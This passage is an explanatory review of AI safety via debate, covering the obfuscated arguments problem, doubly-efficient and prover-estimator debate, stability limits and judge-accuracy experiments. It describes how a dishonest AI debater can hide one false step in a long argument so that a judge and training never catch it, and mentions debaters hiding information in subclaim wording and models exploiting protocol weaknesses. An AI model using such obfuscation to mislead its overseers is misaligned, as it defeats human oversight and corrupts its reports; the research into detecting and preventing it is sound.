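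The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says a test found the number composite and supports this with a two-part proof. One part proves a lemma, and the other shows that if the lemma is true, the test always identifies composites correctly.

The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, choosing X so that both debaters consider the two claims equally likely. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to make progress on factoring RSA-2048 to say which. The dishonest debater can respond to an honest proof in the same way, by saying that one part must be wrong but they don't know which.

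It is easier to see what happens as the debate continues with a much smaller number, such as 8,633, which is 89 times 97. Its smaller factor must be below 93, because 93 times 93 is more than 8,633. Someone who denies that 8,633 has factors is therefore making 91 small claims, that it can't be divided by 2, by 3, and so on up to 92. Only the claim about 89 is false, so a judge who tests one at random will probably find that it holds. For RSA-2048, the same list would include numbers of up to 309 digits.

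Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If the critic can't find an error in the proof, that is some evidence that the proof is correct, whereas a failure to find a factor means very little. Judges could also refuse any argument of the dishonest debater's type. One reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof, which does seem feasible here.

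They expect practical cases to be harder to sort. Even in mathematics, people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### Who has to prove what

When neither debater can point to an error, the judge needs a rule for deciding who wins. A rule that accepts an argument until someone shows a flaw in it rewards entanglement, because a dishonest proposer can win with an obfuscated argument. A rule that rejects an argument on general doubt also rewards it, because a dishonest critic can defeat any correct answer that takes a long argument to defend.

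The judge has little to go on. Suppose they read 100 arguments of 1,024 steps each, half of them entirely correct and half containing one false step. If the judge has time to check ten steps in each, on average they will find the error in fewer than one of the 50 flawed arguments. If they accept every argument in which they found no error, they will accept nearly all the flawed ones. If they instead reject every argument that a critic doubts, they will reject all 50 correct ones.

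Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, which favours the stricter rule. That rule would probably be safer for a single decision. But it has a drawback in training, because a critic who can win by expressing a general doubt gets no extra reward for finding a real error. The proposer would also learn to avoid questions whose correct answers need a long defence, if it could choose its questions, or to give wrong answers with shorter defences.

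What the judge should infer from a vague objection, or from an opponent's silence, depends on how often the critic finds an error when there is one. Under Barnes and Christiano's definition, the honest debater can't supply this information.

The 2020 rules do let the honest debater express their uncertainty precisely. In the logic example, they can say that A is 50% likely to be true, and that if A is true, there is no chance that A implies F. Debaters who give probabilities are scored on accuracy instead of simply winning or losing. Barnes and Christiano introduced this scoring because otherwise a debater who claims to be 99.99% sure of something that is 98% likely would look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time.

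The honest debater has less doubt about each claim as the argument divides into smaller ones. At the start, they are certain that the conclusion is false. After ten rounds, they think any one of the resulting claims is 99.9% likely to be true, while their opponent says 100%. The scoring rule still favours the honest debater on average, because the opponent scores very badly in the rare case that the claim is false. But a judge who looks at only one claim would have to tell 99.9% from 100%.

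### Physics arguments of thirty steps and more

Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The published examples are about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

Each example is a tree of questions, with the original question and its dishonest answer at the top. The dishonest answers to the sub-questions below it are together supposed to imply that answer, and the sub-questions have sub-questions of their own. A tree is flawed if one of the dishonest answers is obviously worse than the honest alternative, or if the answers below a question don't imply the answer above them. Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every question in the tree. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half contained the flaw.

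They considered two ways a judge might recognise these trees. One is to check whether the argument follows the reasoning that led someone to believe its conclusion. An obfuscated argument doesn't, but an honest expert's argument often doesn't either. A physicist may reach the right answer through intuitions and simplifications that a lay judge has no reason to accept. The physicist then has to justify each shortcut or build a longer argument without it.

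Honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, are long and need every step to hold. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest argument trees. In one, they counted around 30 nodes with less than half the tree expanded. In the other, for the "Three bergs" problem, they had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one weak node in that tree, because its author had not worked out which Wikipedia quotations could support it. To repair that part, the debater would have had to discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy from water and air.

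A critic can attack a real weakness in an honest argument even when the answer is right. A person under time pressure may have the right answer but not find a good way to break the argument for it into steps.

The judge also had to make very fine distinctions. At the leaves of the honest trees, the largest disagreement was between a debater who was almost 100% sure of a claim and one who was 96% sure. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

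Small doubts also add up. If an argument has 25 independent steps that must all be right, and each is 96% likely to be right, the whole argument has only about a 36% chance of being right. With 60 steps at 99% each, the chance is about 55%. A critic can therefore admit that every step is very likely true and still give the judge a reason to doubt the conclusion. The judge can't dismiss this case as a trick, because an honest critic should make the same case against an obfuscated argument.

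### What debate can still verify

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument whose individual steps people can understand, even if the whole argument was far too long to read. AI debaters might have a compact understanding of the subject and know which small parts of the argument to show the judge. The judge could then trust the rest because a capable opponent had tried to find flaws in it.

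They came to see this as too optimistic. If the debaters can't tell which part of an argument contains a flaw, they can only search at random. This works if the argument is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion wrong. The argument from a majority of papers is robust in this sense when 66 of 99 papers support the claim, but not when 50 do.

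How large an argument debate can handle depends on how much computation goes into training. Suppose a training run contains a million debates, and a dishonest debater always produces an argument with one false leaf among 1,024. If each debate ends at a random leaf, the judge will catch the debater about 1,000 times, and a large enough penalty could outweigh the benefit of the tactic. After 40 rounds of splitting, however, there are about a trillion leaves, and the chance that a million debates will expose even one false leaf is about one in a million. The model would almost certainly never be penalized for the tactic during training. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem as a possible "quantitative limitation" on debate.

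They say that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computation, the judge can only trust conclusions in a complexity class called MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin is powerful but untrustworthy, and gives Arthur a written proof. Arthur checks it in polynomial time, can make random choices, and may occasionally reach the wrong verdict. NP is similar, except that its judge makes no random choices and no mistakes. Many complexity theorists suspect that MA is no larger than NP. In theory, debate between debaters with unlimited computation can settle problems in PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination, so limiting them to polynomial time removes most of the theoretical gain.

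The loss is smaller in practice, because an AI system can search far more material than a person can. Debate might still let people verify arguments they could never check unaided. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. To them, it seems far more common for a human expert to be 90% confident of an answer than to be able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson can verify step by step. Experts think with concepts that greatly shorten an argument, and they often trust those concepts because of experience, not because they could prove each one from simpler principles.

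An AI system that learns from data may be in the same position. Its concepts may let it answer a question quickly without helping it find a flaw in an argument built from different concepts. Barnes and Christiano suggested that researchers could look either for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or for reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without making it defend each answer in a debate.

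The problem arises even without an opponent. In iterated amplification, a related method, a person breaks a question into sub-questions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. In a comment on the 2020 post, one of its authors explained that this goes wrong if the AI can't answer some of the sub-questions. A set of sub-questions that leads to a wrong answer may look just like one that leads to a right answer, unless someone works through the whole tree of sub-questions.

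### Two suggested ways out

A reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. This seems promising, because an expert may well find the argument odd even if they can't locate the error. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that the expert's reasons might be hard to defend. The expert might only be able to say that they have solved many physics problems and feel that one approach will get messy while another is cleaner. Debate probably works poorly for knowledge that comes from noticing patterns. The dishonest debater also only has to keep the judge from finding the argument suspicious, even if the opponent does.

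A dishonest critic can also accuse a correct argument of being obfuscated. If the judge can't check the accusation, the new debate has the same burden-of-proof problem as the old one. The new debate would help only where it is easier to settle how an argument is built than where it fails. That seems true of RSA-2048, but Barnes and Christiano give no sign that it was true of the physics problems.

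Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand. The honest debater could then search the opponent's text for a contradiction or an unsupported claim and quote it, and the opponent would have to point to the passage that supports the quoted text. According to the reply, this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument, which takes time at least proportional to its length. This again limits debate to MA.

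An AI system can easily write out and search an argument with 1,024 leaves, but doing so with a trillion is impossible. So the suggestion helps with arguments that are long for a person but manageable for a machine, and does not help with larger ones. It also requires the honest debater to recognise the flawed step when they read it.

### How good the evidence is

The mathematical examples show that a debater can hide an error efficiently if nobody can settle the statements it depends on, but they don't show how often this is possible with ordinary questions. The evidence on that comes from the physics arguments, which Barnes and Christiano did not test systematically. One reader noted that in the ball example, the honest debater had spread their doubt over the steps as if they knew only that the conclusion was false. The same reader asked whether other experts had looked at the arguments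 and could find the flaws. The reply was "Not systematically", with an invitation to others to run such experiments.

Another physicist might therefore have found some of the errors quickly. The honest debaters might also have done better with shorter arguments, or with several independent lines of evidence, so that their case could survive a mistake in one of them. But the reply also raised the possibility that AI models could use the tactic even if people aren't naturally very good at it, in which case the human debates might understate the problem.

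*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the problem as one in which the dishonest debater has an efficient strategy, but the honest debater must solve an intractable problem to win. The paper says that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in earlier empirical work and that debaters are likely to be drawn to it in some settings. It cites the 2020 post for this, so it doesn't provide independent evidence that obfuscation is common.

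Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, later trained language models in prover-estimator debate, a form of debate designed to avoid the problem. They report that the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the system or fell into uninformative behaviour. But this is weak evidence about obfuscation. Both debaters started from a model with only about one billion parameters, which sometimes failed to give a valid probability when the rules required one. The questions were about passages several thousand words long, and Guan and Hou assumed anyone with basic reading skills could answer them. They measured how accurate the models' probabilities were and how much reward the models earned, but did not test whether a capable opponent could find an error hidden in a long argument.

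## Can the rules be changed so that a hidden flaw does not pay?

In recursive debate, the honest debater has to point to the false step in the opponent's argument, but sometimes neither debater knows where it is. Since 2020, theorists have looked for rules under which the honest debater can win anyway.

### Writing out every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which drops the earlier assumption of unlimited computing power. The first debater writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and the judge examines only the step that the second debater disputes.

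*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. An AI system has to search the literature, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, leave out studies with clear flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Where this calls for human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear flaw, the system predicts what an expert would say. Checking all these predictions would take an expert a long time, so in the debate the opponent names one it thinks is wrong, and the expert judges only that one.

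Under this scheme, the honest debater needs at most a logarithmic factor more computation than doing the task unchecked would take, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially more. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. If experts might disagree about a step, the first debater predicts the probability of each answer, and the judge samples some answers to see whether the prediction was close.

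An obfuscated argument can't succeed here, because every step is written down and simple enough for the opponent to check. But many useful arguments are too long to write down this way. A model may answer a question in a few steps using patterns it learned in training, while an explanation a person could judge might be as long as the training data.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each of these would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. With recursion, the debater would write only 2,000, because it writes out its own 1,000 steps and then explains only the one that its opponent disputes. But the opponent has to know which step to dispute. A dishonest debater can fill its argument with steps that neither model can settle and get just one of them wrong, and the opponent may then have to check the full million. So doubly-efficient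 debate works for arguments short enough to write out, but when debaters use recursion to handle longer ones, a hidden flaw can again take the opponent too much work to find.

### Posing a problem with a known answer

The 2024 post suggests testing whether a debater can solve the kind of subproblem it claims to have solved. Suppose a dishonest debater says that a large number is prime and that none of several intervals contains a factor. The opponent multiplies two primes of its choice and gives the product to a copy of the dishonest debater that hasn't seen the debate. It then asks the copy whether a certain interval contains a factor, knowing that one of the two primes lies there. If the copy says no, the opponent can show the judge the prime and win.

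This works only if the copy can't tell the planted problem from a real one, since otherwise it could lie about just the real ones. The opponent must also be able to create problems whose answers it knows, which is too hard for some kinds of problem. The post's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. If the problem is to find an input that gives a fixed output, the opponent can't easily produce even one solved example. But the opponent can do so if each problem may specify a different output, because it can choose an input, compute its output, and set that as the target.

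One reader asked why the copy couldn't say "I don't know". The reply was that this answer should count against the debater only if the planted problem and the real one are similarly difficult. Nobody knew how to state that condition usefully, so the proposal did not yet work.

The same discussion covers a milder form of obfuscation, which may be more common. A debater may give the best answer it has found while knowing that more work could turn up a better one. The opponent can often win by putting in more work, so researchers could check whether the verdict changes when they give one side more computing power. This check doesn't help with factoring, because going from no factor to a factor takes a very large amount of extra work.

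### Making the prover bet

Brown-Cohen and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, so the estimator doesn't have to choose a subclaim to attack.

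The debate begins with the prover's yes-or-no answer and the estimator's probability that the correct answer is yes. Each round then has five steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer uses these probabilities to draw one combination at random, and works out whether the current claim would be true in that case.
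5. The prover picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

The prover's reward in each round depends on the random draw. Suppose the estimator gave the current claim a 60% chance of being true and the prover called this too low. The prover gains 0.4 if the draw makes the claim true and loses 0.6 if the draw makes it false. If the estimator's new probabilities also imply a 60% chance, these gains and losses average to zero. The prover can therefore expect to gain only by predicting the direction in which the estimator will be inconsistent.

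In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches one drawn at random using the estimator's first probability. Later rounds count for more. If each stage counts 4 times as much as the one before and there are three rounds of splitting, the initial reward is worth 1/256. The gains and losses in those three rounds are multiplied by 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and those in the judge's round count in full.

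These increasing weights protect an honest prover. A dishonest estimator can give a false probability and defend it for several rounds, but it must eventually either give accurate probabilities, which contradict its earlier ones, or face the judge. The prover gains in either case, and the weights make this gain larger than all its earlier losses.

### One hidden factor in ten intervals

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime. Both debaters know it is actually the product of two different primes, but neither can find them. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller prime into ten intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true. The judge has time to check one interval.

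Under plain recursion, the opponent has to guess which of the ten intervals contains the false claim, so the dishonest debater wins nine times out of ten. If the dishonest debater splits each interval into ten parts, and each of those into ten more, there are 1,000 small intervals, and the opponent finds the false claim only once in 1,000 debates.

Under the prover-estimator rules, the dishonest debater is the prover. The estimator gives the number a 0% chance of being prime, and the prover calls this too low. After seeing the ten claims, the estimator says that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. Every combination the computer can draw includes a false claim, so the number never comes out prime. This matches the estimator's 0%, so the prover gains nothing.

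The estimator would have done badly if it had treated the ten claims as independent and given each a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all ten were true would then be about 35%, which contradicts its earlier estimate of 0%. The prover would have gained, because it had called 0% too low. This is why the rules require a probability for each combination.

The prover now has to choose an interval and bet on whether the estimator's 90% is too low or too high. The judge then checks that interval.

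| The prover's bet | No factor found (90% of the time) | Factor found (10% of the time) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% is too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 90% is too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

The prover can't expect to gain from either bet, because it doesn't know where the factor is. The estimator doesn't know either, but it can express its doubt in numbers without naming the false claim, so the prover gets no reward for the obfuscated argument.

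If the prover had searched the first interval and found no factor, it could call the estimator's 90% for that interval too low and gain 0.1 every time. The estimator could prevent this by searching the same interval. It would then give the first claim a 100% chance of being true and each of the other nine about an 11% chance of being false. The estimator therefore has to know roughly what the prover knows. In the online discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the research team acknowledged in a reply that a much stronger or very different prover might be able to hide flaws from the estimator. The theory is about debaters with similar abilities, such as two copies of one model.

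### Odds that the prover cannot beat

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator is like a bookmaker, and the prover is like a customer who can choose any race and bet either way. The bookmaker can succeed without knowing which horse will win, as long as its customers can't beat its odds with the information they have.

The mathematical version of this idea is computational indistinguishability. It compares two lists of answers to the same subclaims, one containing the true answers and the other generated by a computer using the estimator's probabilities. The estimator's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth for a prover if no test the prover has the computing power to run can tell the lists apart on average. A test that needs far more computing power, such as one that factors the number, might tell them apart easily, but no one in the debate can run it.

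Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists and isn't too much larger than the prover. They start with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability. If the prover has a test that distinguishes these probabilities from the truth, they adjust them to reduce the difference the test detects. They repeat this until the prover has no such test, and show that this takes a limited number of adjustments. The final estimator can call the prover as a subroutine.

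Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that ordinary training would find one.

The bound on the estimator's size also rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each split, because the estimator has to give a probability for every combination of answers. The bound includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the theory works best when the prover splits each claim into a few subclaims.

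### What the theorem promises

The main theorem has one part about honest provers and another about all provers. In both, *d* is the number of rounds of splitting and *ρ* is the factor by which the rewards grow. The factor *ρ* also limits how fragile an honest argument can be.

If the prover can correctly answer every subclaim and its argument is stable enough, it can earn an average of at least

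1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>,

whatever the estimator does. This holds for nearly all questions, with a small allowance for those on which the assumptions fail. And for any strategy that the prover might use, some estimator of limited size can keep its average reward to at most

P(correct)/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*,

where P(correct) is how often the prover's answers are correct. The error *η* can be as small as desired, but a smaller error requires a larger estimator.

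With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that is right only 70% of the time earns at most about 0.0027 + *η*, so the honest prover earns more as long as *η* is below about 0.0012.

A further result is that the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly if training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player chooses a strategy and the other responds to it as well as possible. The prover chooses first because the estimator's probabilities only have to withstand that particular prover's tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest imitating this in practice by updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

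The result needs the assumptions to hold almost without exception. To guarantee that more than 95% of answers are correct, with *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, the prover must be able to answer all the subclaims on all but about 4 in 100,000 questions. Its arguments must also be stable on all but about 4 in 100,000. These figures come from a worst-case proof, so real training may work with many more exceptions, but the theorem gives no estimate of how many.

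The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so the estimator may do badly on some of them, and the judge may still be unable to tell who is right in a particular debate. The theorem assumes that the judge's answers about final claims are correct. If people make systematic mistakes about such claims, the rewards will favour those mistakes.

### Correct arguments that the rules reject

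An argument is stable if small errors about its parts can't cause a large error about its conclusion. More exactly, suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of having the wrong answer. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong, however the errors are combined.

When 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, the argument from the majority has a *ρ* of about 4. If each of the 66 has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most about a 4% chance of being wrong.

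An argument that depends on ten claims all being true has a *ρ* of 10. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion has a 10% chance of being wrong. Mathematical proofs and the physics arguments of 2020 are fragile in this way.

An honest prover can lose reward with an argument of this kind. Suppose a number is prime, and the prover splits the possible factors into ten intervals in each of three rounds. The rewards grow by a factor of 4, so the rules allow only arguments with *ρ* of 4 or less. The estimator wrongly gives the number a 0% chance of being prime. It then estimates that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor, so each claim that an interval has no factor is 90% likely to be true. In the next two rounds, it spreads the remaining doubt over ten smaller claims each time, so the probabilities rise to 99% and 99.9%. Each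 set of estimates is consistent with the previous one.

When the judge finds no factor in the last interval, the prover gains only 0.001. It would have earned 0.0039 from an honest estimator, and it could have earned the same from this dishonest one by agreeing that the number isn't prime and declining to bet. The estimator receives almost no penalty for making a completely false claim at the start.

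Designers could restore the guarantee by setting *ρ* to 10, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward would then be only 1/10,000. Training would need far more debates to detect such a small difference. With a fragile argument, prover-estimator debate does little better than checking claims at random.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that stability matters for usefulness and not for safety. If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still stop a dishonest prover from benefiting, but an honest prover may fail to get credit for a correct answer. They compare this to code review, where a reviewer who can't find a bug in a tangled program can still doubt that it works and ask for tests. The programmer then has to supply enough tests to make the program credible even if some of them are unconvincing.

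A prover can sometimes make an argument stable by finding several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and relying on the majority. If 11 independent reports are each 90% reliable, the majority will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But if all 11 copied a figure from the same handbook, they will all be wrong one time in ten. Independence does matter for safety when a prover uses this method, because the protocol doesn't check for it and the prover can make a weak argument look strong.

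When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented their work online, Barnes praised it technically but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of the obfuscated arguments problem. She said the protocol didn't solve the examples in her 2020 post. She thought the problem had always been to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. This seems a fair description of what the theorem leaves open. The protocol removes the reward for hiding a flaw, but an honest prover whose only argument is long and fragile still can't show that it is right. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they don't know whether most questions have stable arguments.

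### Objecting to a fragile argument

Li and colleagues simplified the rules in October 2026. Their protocol covers the same class of problems, but the second debater now looks only at how the conclusion depends on the subclaims and no longer estimates whether they are true. If the argument is too fragile, the second debater objects and the first debater loses at once. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on it.

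Suppose the limit on *ρ* is 4 and a debater claims that none of ten intervals contains a factor. This argument has a *ρ* of 10, so the second debater can win by pointing out that it exceeds the limit, without looking for the factor. An honest debater who defends a prime number with the same ten claims also loses, so this protocol, too, rejects some correct arguments.

When the argument is within the limit, each random choice has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of picking a false subclaim. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a wrong answer, and repeating the debate about 190 times raises that chance to 95%. If each claim rests on 99 papers, a full search would cover nearly a million final claims.

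This protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works on each question, not just on average, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The second debater therefore doesn't have to adapt to a particular opponent, which should make training more stable. The second debater can also calculate the probabilities for choosing a subclaim without knowing any of the true answers.

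But repetition makes the protocol sensitive to mistakes by the judge. The proof assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, in which case an honest debater never loses and a single loss is enough to expose a lie. If a judge wrongly rejected 1 in 100 true final claims, however, an honest debater would lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time. A practical version would have to allow for some losses.

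Li and colleagues proved a lower limit on checks, so no protocol that learns people's judgements only by asking can do much better. Chen, Kalai and Xi studied a related scheme in 2026 with one AI system and no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, one version of it requires a special case of the same stability condition, so the need for stability seems to extend beyond the prover-estimator rules. To handle more fragile arguments, researchers would have to use further knowledge about how people make judgements or find a way to exploit the dishonest debater's computational limits.

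### From the theory to training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets part of the research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. They say debate needs good human input, a guarantee that training explores enough of what the model could do, and a solution to obfuscated arguments if the training reward is to favour the behaviour people want. They leave that solution to further research. Even with all three, their argument covers only low-stakes settings and relies on training that continues while the model is in use.

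Prover-estimator debate fills some of that gap, but only for questions with stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the safety case still has many other gaps. For example, debaters might hide information in how they word their subclaims.

Guan and Hou describe their work as the first complete attempt to train models under prover-estimator rules. They used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension benchmark. The prover defended one answer and split the claim that this answer was correct into subclaims. Two commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks whether the final subclaims were true.

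The estimator learned from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. A 90% estimate for a false claim gives a penalty of 0.81, while a 50% estimate always gives 0.25. The prover learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for exposing bad estimates and for arguments that led to correct answers, and a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Training updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, to imitate the order of play in the theory. The main experiment ran for at most 100 iterations, so the prover had no more than 20 updates.

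Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou note that an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. Larger models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters had similar problems, though the 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations.

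In one debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage. The prover hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with Guan and Hou's claim that the models learned to exploit weaknesses. The training results look more like a failure to learn the game than successful cheating.

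The experiment also departed from the theory in important ways. The estimator's reward was not the opposite of the prover's, so the game was not zero-sum. The estimator could give each subclaim a separate probability, whereas the theorem needs probabilities for whole combinations of subclaims. Guan and Hou kept the debates short to save computing power, and the judge's verdicts were noisy.

Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the theory. They argue that the failure was structural and not just a result of small models, because the theory's incentives gave the models no signal they could learn from. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since small models, noisy verdicts and incoherent subclaims occurred together. The failure is evidence against this implementation, and it also shows why the gap in the proof matters, since a good estimator may exist even if training never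 finds it.

They suggest first checking that the judge's verdicts are reliable, then improving the subclaims and training the estimator separately before the two models compete. They would then test the protocol on long arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

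## Do judges pick the right answer when they hear both sides?

Most debate experiments have used simpler rules than prover-estimator debate. The experimenters choose a question whose answer they know, AI systems or people argue about it, and a judge who doesn't know the answer decides. The experimenters can then count how often the judge is right, but they can't tell from that count alone whether entanglement caused the wrong verdicts. To find out, someone has to read the debates and see whether the judge lacked evidence, lost track of the exchange, or heard no good reply from the correct side.

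### Stories that the judge cannot read

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers mostly tested debate on QuALITY, the reading comprehension benchmark in Guan and Hou's experiment. The debaters know more than the judge only because they have read the story and the judge hasn't. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried this with human debaters and judges. Judges did no better with one or two rounds of argument than with none.

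*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported that judges picked the right answer 84% of the time in debate, compared with 74% in consultancy. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. The study had 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges could question the debaters and chose when to stop, though each extra round slightly lowered their score.

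The study also looked at why judges went wrong. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or just after changing their mind, so the debaters couldn't answer the judge's final reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of the errors happened because the consultant kept the relevant evidence from the judge. An opponent seems to make such concealment harder. But the 46% figure doesn't show whether the honest debater overlooked the argument or the opponent drew them into a different dispute.

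Later studies replaced the human debaters with language models. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, which also hid the story from the judge, non-expert human judges were up to 88% accurate, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. On those tasks, debate had little or no advantage over consultancy.

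### What a verified quotation does

In the New York University experiment, a debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted the quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were word for word, but anything else a debater wrote could be false.

Quoting from the story makes entanglement harder. A dishonest debater can't invent a passage, and if they misdescribe the plot, the opponent can quote the lines that show otherwise, so the judge doesn't have to choose between one debater's word and the other's. The honest debater can also search the whole story and, with enough rounds, could show all of it to the judge. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. The physics debates of 2019 and 2020 had no such text to check an obfuscated argument against.

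Quotations don't settle every dispute. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) give an example of a debate about a family travelling through space. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and quotes a character who hopes to build a community and have many children. The other says they are travelling to make money, and quotes the grandfather boasting about a hundred million dollars. Both quotations are real, so the judge has to decide which one bears on the question, but at least the disagreement is about a few sentences that everyone can see.

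Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much the judge gained from the debaters' replies to each other. They used a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and compared debate with three kinds of consultancy on 433 questions.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| A case for one answer, which is right half the time | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
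| A case for each answer, read together but written independently | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing a case for both answers. Letting the two sides reply to each other added only two points, and judges were just as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could reply. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the models refuted each other badly or the judge didn't benefit from their refutations.

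These experiments therefore show that a judge benefits from seeing the best evidence for each side. They provide much less evidence about whether an honest debater can untangle a misleading argument, since the judge could often decide without that. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can also read the story, which suggests that part of the benefit came from finding the right passage.

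### Code and puzzles in full view

In their own experiments, Elasky and colleagues showed the judge the whole problem, with no hidden text, along with the proposer's answer. The judge had to decide whether the answer was correct. They used 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests to score the solutions, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and must then produce a new grid exactly. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a shorter account revised in June 2026, added competition mathematics.

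The critic in these debates was free to agree with the proposer, and both could win if the answer was right and the critic said so. One researcher from the earlier debate studies objected that this wasn't adversarial debate and sounded more like a grader with extra scaffolding. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it wasn't adversarial. The results therefore show what happens when a critic has no reason to attack a correct answer, which is much easier for an honest proposer than a zero-sum game.

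The measure of judge performance is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. If 61% of the answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is accurate 61% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.38, because it never catches a wrong answer.

Each row in the table pairs a stronger debating model with a weaker judge from the same family. The last number in the name of a Qwen or gpt-oss model is its size in billions of parameters.

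| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
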